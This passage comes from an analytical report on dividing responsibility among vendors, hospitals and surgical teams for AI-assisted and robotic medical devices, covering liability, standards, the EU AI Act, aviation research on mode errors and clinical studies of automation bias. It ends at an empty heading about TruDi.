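Vendors object that they should not answer for treatment they do not control. A vendor cannot examine the patient, and may be unable to stop a surgeon from using a device outside its approved purpose. This is a good argument against making the vendor liable for everything that happens during an operation, but a weaker one against the principle, which covers only risks that the vendor is well placed to know about and reduce.

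Citeline reports that the law professor Frank Pasquale would make the vendor strictly liable if AI or a robot replaces the physician entirely, so the patient would not have to prove negligence. If the technology assists a physician, the vendor and physician could share liability on a sliding scale. The hospital could still be liable even if the system is fully autonomous. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* includes the institution that deployed the system, and whoever maintains it, among the natural defendants.

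Vendors also have more influence over clinical use than the objection suggests, since they write the instructions and often train the users. Schwartz told Citeline that poor training can get manufacturers into serious legal trouble. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, Washington's highest court held that the da Vinci robot's manufacturer had to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon.

### Whether liability would drive away useful support

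The other objection is that vendors will stop helping if every piece of advice can lead to a lawsuit. Lavelle and Gorbey quote the saying "no good deed goes unpunished". The physician in *Malander* had a good reason to call Medtronic, and future patients would be worse off if nobody answered such calls.

So far there is little evidence of a general withdrawal of vendor support. Lavelle and Gorbey themselves wrote in 2014 that companies were offering technical support through more and more channels, even as these claims became more frequent. BIOTRONIK's remote programming and Stryker's specialists suggest that live support is still a large business in 2026. But courts have rejected many of the claims, so this history cannot show what vendors would do if patients usually won. Vendors also have a strong reason to keep the support, because they need it to sell complicated devices.

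Vendors will more likely keep their staff in the room and tell them to say less. Repeating the approved labelling is legally safer than interpreting an unusual reading, though the interpretation may be what the physician needs. Vendors can also protect themselves by contract. Law360's *AI in the Operating Room* (2024), written for device makers, recommends terms that exclude liability for errors in data processing. Such a term may determine whether the hospital or the vendor pays, but it would not ordinarily bind an injured patient who never agreed to it.

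Software could also take over some of the advice. Law360 predicts that claims will target the product rather than the representative when AI does the monitoring or makes the recommendations. That could leave some patients in the United States worse off, because federal law might block a claim over advice from software that is part of a device with premarket approval, even if the patient could have sued over the same advice from a technician.

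## The view that duties should be divided in writing among vendor, hospital and team

Some people think the hospital should have duties of its own, because neither the clinicians nor the vendor sees enough of what can go wrong to carry most of the responsibility. The surgeon knows the patient, and the vendor knows how the software has failed in other hospitals. But they may not know whether the hospital installed the latest update, or whether the nurse on shift has ever set up the robot, and the hospital can find out both. On this view, each task also needs a named owner before the first patient arrives.

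Supporters worry about gaps like the one in Stryker's set-up instructions for Mako, which leave unclear who keeps the patient out of the room. The gap usually won't matter, but when a check fails, the specialist may expect the nurse to hold the patient back while the nurse waits for the specialist to speak up.

In *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*, Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022) cite a review of US reports on robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013. About 62% of the injuries involved a device malfunction, while operator errors accounted for 7.1% of the problems and badly positioned patients for 6.3%. They also cite an estimate that wrong configuration and settings cause nearly 43% of equipment failures in surgery. These figures are hard to reconcile, and incident reports are a poor sample because hospitals often leave out malfunctions that hurt nobody. Still, if a robot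 stops because someone entered the wrong settings, it is hard to blame the vendor or the team without knowing who was supposed to enter them and who was supposed to check them.

### Responsibility agreements under IEC 80001-1

A responsibility agreement is a written record of what each of several organisations will do to manage a risk they share. The idea comes from hospital networks, where heart monitors, drug pumps and office computers from different companies may run side by side. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, introduced these agreements in the 2010 edition of IEC 80001-1. The current edition is *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (2021).

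Under the same main title, ISO (2014), the International Organization for Standardization, published a guide to writing the agreements. The parties are the hospital, the device manufacturers and the IT suppliers. ISO gives the example of a software upgrade to the network:

1. Before the upgrade, someone works out which medical devices it could affect. This takes either detailed engineering knowledge or the manufacturer's help.
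2. Whoever accepts that job then tests the affected systems with the new software.
3. Where practicable, there is also a tested way back to the old version.

The agreement sets out how this process starts, who notifies whom, when and with what information, and how the others must respond. An annex to the guide contains a RACI chart, a common management table that lists who is responsible for doing each task, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult and inform.

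A hospital could use the same steps for an AI-assisted device. Suppose a vendor releases a new version of its planning software that draws the edge of the bone slightly differently. The agreement could require the vendor to describe the change in advance, the hospital to run some old scans through the new version, and the surgeon to look at the differences before the next operation. Without an agreement, the surgeon might first notice the change during an operation.

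In the final draft of the current edition, IEC (2021) allows a hospital to assign responsibility for managing risk to another organisation, such as the vendor, but the hospital remains accountable for the process. Its top management must appoint a qualified risk manager, record who may review and approve the safety documents, and make sure these people know their duties.

The standard covers connected devices and software, not the conduct of an operation. ISO does not list the surgeon among the parties, although the agreement should identify the roles of clinical staff. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The Johner Institute's *DIN EN IEC 80001-1:2023*, a consultancy's review of the German version, criticizes the new edition for stating objectives without verifiable requirements for meeting them.

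The Johner Institute also observes that manufacturers increasingly operate health IT systems on behalf of hospitals and patients. The old edition did not apply to a manufacturer that took sole responsibility for the network, but the new edition drops this exception. This matters for vendors that run monitoring centres, because they now operate equipment as well as supply it.

### England's paired safety standards

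England divides these duties more specifically, with one standard for the manufacturer of a health IT system and another for the organisation that uses it. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes both. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to manage clinical risks, maintain safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 requires the hospital or other care provider to assess and manage the risks of putting the system into use. The current versions date from 2018 and cover medical devices.

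The supplier's documents link the two standards. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, requires a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log, which is a running list of the ways the system could harm a patient. These must be good enough for the deploying organisation to make its own informed risk assessment. For example, a manufacturer might record that its software sometimes misses a rhythm when the signal is noisy. The hospital would then have to assess that risk on its own wards, where nobody may be free to repeat a noisy recording at night.

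Dividing the assessment between the manufacturer and the hospital is better than asking either to do all of it, because the manufacturer cannot know the night staffing and the hospital cannot inspect the code. But this division depends on a candid hazard log, and the manufacturer has a commercial reason to understate hazards.

NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes the requirement to developers as legally binding. According to the review, however, health and care bodies must still only "have regard to" the current standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Parliament has since changed the law to make a duty to comply possible from July 2025, and an extension to IT providers took effect in February 2026. NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use these powers.

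NHS England began the review in December 2024, partly because of the risks of AI. Its consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. NHS England plans to publish a report on the responses and then revise the standards, so the 2018 versions still apply. NHS England's focus groups identified gaps including AI governance and work across organisations, both of which are central to a device that vendor staff and clinicians run together.

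### The Leiden proposals

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, a group at Leiden University, propose two instruments designed for robots. The first is a Robot Impact Assessment, which has six steps:

1. Establish the context, including who takes part in the operation, what each person is responsible for and whether the staff have adequate training.
2. Describe the robot, its tasks and how much it does by itself.
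3. Identify the laws that apply.
4. Identify the medical and technical risks, with their likelihood, their severity and the chance that someone would detect a failure.
5. Decide how to reduce each risk and who is accountable for doing so.
6. Monitor the results, consult the people involved and establish where to report malfunctions.

The fourth step is particularly useful for AI-assisted devices. A slightly misplaced bone outline may be harder to notice than a stopped robot arm, so the outline might deserve the more careful check even if it goes wrong less often.

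The second instrument is "Robo-Terms", modelled on Incoterms, a set of standard terms that buyers and sellers use in international trade. Under the term "free on board", for instance, the seller bears the risk of damage until the goods are on the ship, and the buyer bears it from then on. Traders don't have to negotiate that point in each contract. Robo-Terms would similarly provide standard terms for who has which role and responsibility at each stage of using a surgical robot.

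The comparison with shipping works best for stages that follow one another. The vendor could be responsible for the robot until it passes its checks, and the hospital could then take over. The comparison works less well during the operation because cargo changes hands at a definite moment, while a surgeon may be holding the robot's arm as the software limits its movement and a specialist changes the plan on the screen. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues acknowledge that Robo-Terms need more work and report no trial of either instrument.

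They also give the hospital a large role. It should employ well-trained surgeons and support staff, and have standard procedures for risk assessment, care before the operation and informed consent. They raise the problem of a robot that stalls halfway through an operation. The surgeon has to finish by hand, but the vendor's training may have covered only the robot. If the patient is injured, the vendor can blame the surgeon's inexperience and the surgeon can blame the stall. The hospital could reduce the risk of that dispute by making someone responsible for practising the manual finish beforehand.

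### Provider and deployer in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides some of these duties by law. The "provider" is the party that puts an AI system on the market, usually the vendor. The "deployer" is the party that uses it under its own authority, usually the hospital. The scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also covers providers based outside the EU, such as an American vendor selling in Europe.

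The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, this category includes most AI-enabled medical devices, because EU device law requires an outside body to assess them before sale. A robot whose software uses no AI is outside the Act, however autonomous it is.

Article 13 requires the provider to explain the system well enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's purpose and accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may be unsafe, the maintenance and updates it needs, and the measures for human oversight. Where relevant, they must also explain how to collect and interpret the system's logs, the automatic records of what it did.

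Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, and to reject an output or stop the system safely. The provider can meet these requirements by building a safeguard into the device or by identifying a measure for the hospital to carry out.

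Article 26 sets out what the deployer must staff and monitor. The hospital must:

- use the system according to the instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose;
- monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk;
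- keep logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

Article 26's requirement for authority could change how a hospital uses vendor staff. If a robot like Mako used AI, a hospital that left all oversight to the vendor's specialist, who has no authority over the treatment, would probably not meet the requirement. The hospital would need someone who could reject the plan.

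Monitoring centres are harder to classify. If a vendor's technicians run the algorithm and send the clinic a finished report, the vendor may be the deployer as well as the provider, since it is using the system under its own authority. The clinic might argue that it isn't a deployer because it uses only the report. The contract should specify who staffs the oversight, but the parties can't use it to avoid duties that the Act places on them.

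### Dates and changes for medical devices

None of these three articles applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), it postpones the high-risk rules to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. For stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, the rules apply from 2 December 2027.

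A vendor that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. This may give vendors a reason to delay major improvements, and two similar robots in neighbouring operating rooms could fall under different rules.

Providers and deployers already have a duty to support their staff's AI literacy. The Omnibus keeps this duty in a softer form that does not require anyone to reach a particular level. The duty also covers others who operate a system on the organisation's behalf, which could include a vendor's specialist working at the hospital's screens.

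Device makers had lobbied for AI rules to apply only through EU device law. They failed, so vendors must satisfy both device law and the AI Act. But a new paragraph in *AI Act Documents* allows the European Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements where device law already gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed measures. It may limit Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 26, so the vendor's duties under the Act could shrink while the hospital's stay the same.

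A larger change is possible, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different section of the Act's annex (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The Omnibus made the same move for machinery, so only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to AI in machines. If the EU treated medical devices the same way, Articles 13, 14 and 26 would no longer apply to them directly. Taylor Wessing expects device law to contain the AI requirements instead, but rules written mainly for manufacturers might not reproduce the hospital's duty to provide staff for oversight.

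### The limit of the FDA's powers

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 26. The FDA controls which devices a company may sell and for what purposes, and it can require warnings, instructions and, for some devices, training. But it does not regulate the practice of medicine, and federal law bars it from interfering with a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device on a patient for any condition. States license physicians, and hospitals decide which of them may use a robot.

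The FDA places some duties on hospitals after a device may have caused harm. If a device may have caused or contributed to a death, the hospital must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer, and it must ordinarily report serious injuries to the manufacturer. When the FDA cleared iRhythm's platform, it could say in the terms of use that the treating professional was responsible for interpretation, but it had no general power to make a clinic give that professional enough time to read the report.

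An American hospital that wants a complete division of duties therefore has to write most of it into its own policies and its contract with the vendor. A large hospital is free to design a sensible division, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's terms.

### An illustrative division for a knee replacement

The table below gives an example of how duties might be divided in writing for a robot-assisted knee replacement. It starts from how Stryker divides the work on Mako and does not reproduce any hospital's rules.

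| Task | Doer | Checker | Person with authority | Accountable party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan check | Vendor's specialist | Hospital radiographer | Surgeon, who can order another scan | Vendor |
| Plan before surgery | Vendor's specialist drafts it | Surgeon, against the scan | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| Registration (matching the bone to the model) | Surgeon | Vendor's specialist, using the system's accuracy reading | Surgeon | Surgeon |
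| Plan change during surgery | Vendor's specialist enters it | Surgeon, who reads the new value aloud before cutting | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| Fault in the robot | Vendor's specialist diagnoses it | Operating-room nurse, against a written checklist | Surgeon, who decides whether to finish by hand | Vendor for the diagnosis; hospital for having manual instruments ready |
| Incident report | Nurse in charge and vendor's specialist each write one | Hospital's device safety officer compares them | Device safety officer, who can send either back | Hospital |

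The surgeon keeps authority over every step of the treatment, as supporters of the first view would want. The table differs from the usual arrangement mostly in its second column of names. If the patient moves during the CT scan and the specialist misses it, the radiographer has a chance to catch it before the surgeon approves a plan based on that scan. Because the nurse and the specialist write separate incident reports, the hospital doesn't have to rely on an account from an employee of the company whose robot may have failed.

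Assigning duties in a table is easier than ensuring that people can carry them out. A radiographer may know what a blurred scan looks like without knowing how much blur the vendor's software can tolerate, in which case the second check adds little. The surgeon is listed as checker, decision-maker and accountable party for the plan, so a surgeon in a hurry defeats all three safeguards. A hospital could add a second surgeon, but that costs money and might delay operations.

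The last column also does not determine who pays, since an injured patient can still sue anyone the law makes liable. A court might treat the table as evidence of who had taken on which duty, and that could discourage a vendor from agreeing to such a table.

### Whether contracts change behaviour

Critics say that written agreements shift blame without changing the work. This is true of some contract terms. Law360 advised device makers to exclude liability for data-processing errors, but such a clause doesn't make anyone check the data more carefully. A clause requiring a second person to look at a scan is different, because the hospital can check the next day whether they did.

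Even a duty of that kind can be used to shift blame. Because Article 14 lets the provider identify safeguards for the hospital to carry out, a vendor could fill its instructions with checks that a team in a busy operating room will never complete. After an injury, the vendor could point to the check that the team skipped. Someone from the hospital should try the list during a real working day before signing it.

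The English standards are the nearest thing to a test of this view, and the results are not very encouraging. In 2025 NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and clinical safety officers, who consistently described the current ways of securing compliance as insufficient. Clinical safety officers had already warned that January that organisations' historical failure to comply could put patients at risk, according to Mediformatica's *DCB0160 standard*. By then England had had the standards for about 15 years and had trained thousands of safety officers, so writing down duties and naming an officer was evidently not enough.

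Despite poor compliance, the duties may still be useful when people carry them out. NHS England credits the standards with identifying and reducing clinical risks, though it is judging its own work and doesn't compare harm before and after. The focus groups all wanted to keep mandatory requirements and asked for clearer consequences for breaking them. Some participants were safety officers, whose jobs exist because of the standards, but manufacturers also took part.

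The AI Act will have stronger penalties. Providers and deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far these fines apply to public bodies, so some public hospitals may face little financial pressure.

Naming one owner for a duty may also make everyone else less watchful. A nurse who notices something odd on the screen may keep quiet because the table assigns that job to the specialist. A good agreement would require everyone to speak up whatever their tasks are, but a sentence in a contract may not be enough to make a junior nurse interrupt a surgeon.

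The objection is strong against liability clauses and duties that nobody inspects, but weaker against a short list of specific checks, with time set aside for them and someone to confirm they are done. How much such a list would reduce harm is unknown.

### The factual questions that divide the three views

The disagreement is partly about fairness, but much of it depends on facts. The first view works only if the operating team can follow what the device is doing. If surgeons often don't know which mode a robot is in, it is much harder to justify holding them responsible for what it does next.

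The second view partly depends on whether vendor staff can monitor the device any better. They may know the software well and still miss a problem, especially if they watch several patients at once or can't see the operating room.

Supporters of a written division often point to aviation, where the manufacturer, the airline and the crew have separate duties. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues compare hospitals to airlines. The comparison helps only if hospitals have, or could create, the conditions that make the division work in aviation.

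Training matters to all three views. If a few days of practice can teach a team to understand the device and recognise its failures, the first view becomes more reasonable and the hospital's main duty is to provide that practice. If the team still struggles to do so after good training, the vendor should take on more of the responsibility through the device's design.

The authority to override a device protects the patient only if someone can use it in time. A table of duties can allow a surgeon to stop a bone mill, but the surgeon still has to notice the error before the mill has cut too far.

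## Whether the operating team can follow what the device is doing

Much of the research on whether people can follow an automated device comes from aviation, because airline pilots have long worked with machines that change their own behaviour mid-task. A large part of this research concerns mode errors, the mistakes people make when they are wrong about which mode a device is in.

### How a mode error arises

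A hypothetical drug pump has two modes. The number on its screen means milligrams per hour in dose mode and millilitres per hour in volume mode. The syringe contains 10 mg of the drug per millilitre, and the nurse wants the patient to receive 5 mg an hour.

The nurse types "5". In dose mode, the pump delivers 0.5 mL an hour, which contains 5 mg. In volume mode, it delivers 5 mL an hour, which contains 50 mg, ten times the intended dose.

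The nurse typed the right number for dose mode, but the pump was in volume mode. A colleague may have switched it to flush the line and forgotten to switch it back. Or the pump may have changed modes without anyone in the room choosing it, because it detected a syringe it did not recognise or because its software returned to volume mode after a battery change.

The screen shows the mode, but perhaps only as a small "mL/h" beside a large "5". The nurse remembers that the device was in dose mode an hour ago, sees the expected number and moves on to another patient. A 50 mL syringe that should last 100 hours will now be empty in 10. Staff would eventually discover the mistake from the empty syringe, but they would probably notice a change in the patient's condition first.

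*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes a cockpit display with much the same weakness. Pilots of one highly automated airliner used the same window to enter either a rate or an angle of descent. A rate of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same there as an angle of 2.5 degrees, so pilots had to check the mode separately.

Pilots could also change the mode without meaning to. Three different actions could engage one descent mode, which reduced the engines to idle and contributed to a fatal crash at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot could pull the altitude knob after selecting a lower altitude, pull the speed knob while the aircraft was in a certain other mode, or select a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. A pilot who did the last of these might have thought it changed only the altitude setting.

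Older devices usually stayed in the mode the user had set. Sarter and Woods argue that users of newer systems need "mode awareness", which includes both knowing the system's current setting and anticipating what it will do next. Without it, a user can make a serious mistake by doing nothing while the device continues a task that someone should have stopped.

Mode awareness is harder to maintain when several people can operate the same system without each other's agreement. This is a particular concern for a device like Mako, because the surgeon may know exactly how the software works but not what the specialist has just entered.

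### Why people step in late

A device can behave differently from what the user expects for some time before the user notices and is surprised. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) concludes that such surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the user has gaps in understanding how it works, and the feedback about its present and future behaviour is weak.

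Crews generally discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, for example when it flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then, they have lost some of the time they needed to correct it. A surgeon would be in the same position if the first sign of a wrong plan was a cut in the wrong place.

People may also respond less well once a machine has taken over the work. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a 2017 review, cites laboratory experiments in which people who were no longer controlling a system reacted more slowly and less accurately. This matters more for robots that cut while the surgeon supervises than for the many surgical robots that the surgeon controls continuously.

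### What pilots missed in the simulator

Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots on the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, a computer that can steer the aircraft along a programmed route. Fourteen of the pilots had experience flying the aircraft, and six were finishing their training on it. The experienced pilots averaged about 1,000 hours in cockpits with this kind of automation.

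Each pilot flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as the second pilot and air traffic control. The researchers built in problems similar to those they had collected from pilots and training sessions. An observer recorded what each pilot did, and during quiet periods the researchers asked what the pilot expected the system to do.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. Unusual situations caused much more trouble, as these examples show.

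| Situation | What the pilot needed to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a take-off at 40 knots | The automatic throttle will restore take-off power unless the pilot disconnects it | 4 of 20 said at once that they would disconnect it, and one of them didn't know why it was necessary |
| Starting an automatic approach | The aircraft will not descend until someone has selected a lower altitude | 8 of 20 engaged the approach mode without doing this and were surprised when the aircraft stayed level |
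| Leaving the approach mode to avoid other traffic | There are three ways to do it | 3 of 20 knew all three, and 7 knew none |
| Abandoning a landing | The mode for climbing away becomes available below 2,000 feet | 5 of 20 knew the altitude |
| Losing the radio signal that guides the descent | The guidance markings disappear from the main display | Some pilots took several minutes to notice |

The lost signal is perhaps the most worrying result for clinical devices. The pilots were looking directly at the display, but the sign of trouble was something missing from it. Similarly, when a monitoring report leaves out an abnormal rhythm, nothing on the page draws attention to the gap. The study did not measure the delays precisely, so it gives no average detection time.

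Five of the six pilots in training forgot at least once to activate a mode after entering new targets for it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups differed greatly on only three of the study's tasks. A pilot can misunderstand the system for years because ordinary flying seldom produces the unusual situations that would reveal the mistake.

Some pilots did not know they had these gaps. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." A surgeon with the same false confidence would have no reason to ask the vendor for help or to refuse a case. This is a problem for the view that the operating team should stay responsible, because that view depends on clinicians recognising when they don't understand a device.

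Still, the study is stronger evidence of gaps in pilots' understanding than of danger. The researchers chose situations they expected to be difficult, so the proportions do not show how often pilots get into trouble on ordinary flights. Several results, including the one on take-off, come from what pilots said they would do. Two pilots said they would hold the throttles back by hand, which might have worked.

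Sarter and Woods later ran a full simulation study on the Airbus A320, one of the most automated airliners of its time, and found that mode errors and surprises still occurred. Pilots also seemed more liable to step in late or not at all, possibly because the aircraft's systems did more on their own and were more closely linked. A more advanced device is therefore not necessarily easier to follow.

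*Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 2007) tested detection more directly. Twelve airline pilots flew simulated landing approaches in which they set an angle of descent. During one approach, an experimenter triggered the mode that controls the rate of descent instead, and the aircraft dropped below its intended path. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft was significantly off course.

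Those pilots had not chosen the wrong mode themselves, so they could not remember choosing it. Their situation was fairly close to that of a surgeon whose specialist has selected the wrong setting. A surgeon has some extra information, such as the feel of the bone, but tests are needed to show whether this is enough.

### Two explanations of surprise

Researchers disagree about why people miss these changes. The psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey argue that people come to trust automation that has worked well for a long time and check it less, so they miss signs that it is going wrong. Rankin, Woltjer and Field argue that people fit what they see into their current understanding of the situation, and revise it only when the mismatch becomes too obvious to ignore.

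The explanations suggest different remedies. If the main problem is that surgeons trust the device too much, a hospital might train them to check it more often. If surgeons check but misunderstand what they see, the vendor may need to redesign the display or make the device behave more predictably.

De Boer and Dekker, in *Models of Automation Surprise*, compared the explanations using questionnaires from 200 pilots, a sample they consider representative of Dutch airline pilots. The questionnaire asked pilots to recall the last time they had thought something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 described such an event.

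The survey suggests that surprises are common and usually harmless. Each pilot has about three a year. About 90% of the events did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one damaged it.

The two researchers then looked for results on which the explanations would differ:

- **Trust afterwards.** The trust explanation predicts that even one failure can greatly reduce trust. But 59% of the pilots reported no change, and only 9% reported a large reduction.
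- **Discovery.** If pilots miss problems because they have stopped checking, an alarm or a colleague should often be what alerts them. But 89% of the pilots noticed the problem themselves. An alerting system warned 7%, and the other pilot told 5%.
- **Cause.** The trust explanation predicts that pilots will mostly mention too much trust or poor awareness of the situation. More of them mentioned a system malfunction, a wrong manual input or a lack of knowledge.

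De Boer and Dekker conclude that the results fit the second explanation better. The evidence on trust is reasonably good, although it relies on pilots' memories. The evidence on discovery is weaker, because a pilot who never noticed a surprise could not report it. People may also prefer to remember solving a problem themselves.

The evidence on causes is the weakest. Pilots could choose several causes for each event, and they gave 315 for the 180 events. They chose too much trust 38 times, which the paper reports as 12%. That figure is a share of causes, while the paper's 63% for system malfunction is a share of events. As a share of events, too much trust comes to 21%. Lack of knowledge was at 19%, so if that is also a share of events, pilots chose too much trust slightly more often.

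The paper also treats most of the reported malfunctions as misunderstandings, on the grounds that certified aircraft systems rarely break. This may be right for airliners, but it would be a risky assumption for a clinical device, where a surgeon who reports that the software was wrong may be correct.

Both explanations can apply to the same surgeon, who might misunderstand a robot's software and also check it too rarely because the last hundred operations went well. The survey is a good reason not to blame every surprise on carelessness, but it doesn't show that surgeons pay enough attention.

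### Monitors and pumps in clinical use

Doctors and nurses have had similar difficulties with computerised equipment. *Adapting to New Technology in the Operating Room* (Cook and Woods, 1996) describes how anaesthetists used a new monitoring system during 22 heart operations. The system combined readings from previously separate devices on a shared screen with windows and menus. This gave the anaesthetists more options, but they also had to manage the screen while looking after the patient.

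They adapted by setting up the screen so that they wouldn't have to search through menus at a busy moment, which Cook and Woods call "system tailoring". Where they couldn't make the system fit their work, they changed how they worked ("task tailoring").

This partly supports the first view, since skilled clinicians found ways to cope with an awkward device. But coping often means using only the familiar parts of a system. Sarter and Woods found that pilots, too, stayed proficient in only some of the available modes. The familiar parts may be enough until something unusual happens and the clinician has to use the others under pressure.

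Woods and Sarter explain that when a patient deteriorates or a machine fails, people have more to watch, discuss and decide. A device that is awkward to use also takes up more of their time just when they have the least to spare. An anaesthetist can tolerate a confusing menu during a quiet operation, but the same menu can badly delay them when the patient's blood pressure falls.

Obradovich and Woods, in *Users as Designers* (1996), examined a pump that delivered medication to pregnant women at home to prevent early labour. Its design allowed mode errors, its alarms were ambiguous, and it gave poor feedback about what it was doing. Users had developed their own ways to guard against mistakes.

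These studies show that the conditions for mode errors can exist in medicine, including for professionals who use the equipment regularly. They do not give an error rate for clinical equipment today, because they are old and cover particular devices, and a modern pump may have a much better screen.

In their aviation research, Woods and Sarter describe "going sour" accidents, in which a small, recoverable problem becomes serious through a series of misunderstandings between people and automation. The idea first came from a study of operating-room incidents. They say that research on doctors using computerised systems in critical care has found the same kinds of patterns as their research on pilots.

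### How machine-learning errors differ from mode errors

In a mode error, the device is in a different state from the one the user thinks it is in. A good display can help because the device records its own mode and can show it clearly. The imaginary pump could fill its screen with "VOLUME MODE" and prompt the nurse to confirm the dose in milligrams.

A machine-learning error can happen even when everyone knows the mode and the device is doing its intended job. Suppose a surgeon puts a navigation system into tracking mode. The mode display is correct and the surgeon knows which mode the system is in, but the system shows the tip of the instrument 4 mm from where it really is.

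The software can display its mode, but it usually cannot warn the surgeon of an error in position because it has no separate record of the true position. Some systems report a confidence score with each output, which helps if mistakes usually come with low scores. But a wrong output can still have a high score, especially when the patient differs from those in the training data.

iRhythm's algorithm can mislabel a rhythm even when no one has chosen a wrong setting, and the company's technicians have to look at the recording itself to find and correct the mistake.

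The two kinds of error therefore need different checks. To catch a mode error, the surgeon can read the mode aloud and say what the device should do next. A machine-learning error can make the screen itself wrong, so the surgeon needs to check it against something other than the same output, for example by touching a known point on the skull with the instrument and seeing whether the screen shows it there.

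Machine-learning errors are also harder to learn from. A pilot can learn that selecting a lower altitude near the old target will change the mode, because it happens every time. A surgeon may never find such a simple rule for when software misjudges the edge of a bone. The cause could be an unusual bone, a blurred scan or some combination that nobody has identified.

Both kinds of error can occur in the same operation, and an update can make either more likely. Sarter and Woods warned that changes between software versions could cause difficulties for flight crews. An update to an AI-assisted device could leave every button and label the same while changing which patients the software makes errors on.

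A wrong bone outline may look normal, which is a problem for rules that rely on people to notice abnormal behaviour, such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

### What clinicians do with wrong AI output

Several experiments have tested whether clinicians catch wrong output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast X-rays and rate how suspicious each one was. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a rating for each X-ray. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

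| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The result probably overstates the danger to patients somewhat, because the radiologists were rating on a standard scale, where choosing a neighbouring category counts as a mistake but may not always change the treatment.

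*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 clinicians on written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. They had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Help from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by about three percentage points, or about four if the model also explained its answer.

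A deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Adding explanations hardly helped, leaving accuracy about nine points below the starting level. The explanations were images that highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the model. They could have alerted clinicians that the model was relying on the wrong part of the X-ray, but most apparently did not use them that way.

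*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on AI, received diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. Those given advice with deliberate errors in some cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those given advice with no planted errors.

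These experiments do not show that clinicians would be better off without AI. Whether they would depends on how often the AI is wrong and how well they would do alone. Suppose every group of radiologists in the mammography experiment would be right 75% of the time without help. Given the figures in the table, the very experienced group would then benefit from AI if fewer than about 20% of its suggestions were wrong. For the inexperienced group, the limit would be about 8%.

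The same device could therefore help one hospital and harm another, even if the software performed identically in both. A hospital that bought it to support its least experienced staff would need the software to be right more often than a hospital staffed by specialists would.

Clinicians may behave differently with real patients. They can examine the patient again, ask a colleague or wait for another test, and they know that a mistake could hurt someone. But they are often tired and busy, and some may lose diagnostic skill after using AI regularly. None of these experiments involved surgery, where the surgeon may see or feel that something is wrong but has less time to think.

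On balance, the experiments cast serious doubt on treating a clinician's approval as proof of an independent check, because a surgeon who approves a plan may not have found out whether it is right. This doesn't by itself make the vendor responsible, since a hospital could require the surgeon to look at the scan before seeing the software's outline. But if nobody arranges such a check, the surgeon's approval adds less safety than it seems to.

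### The reports about TruDi

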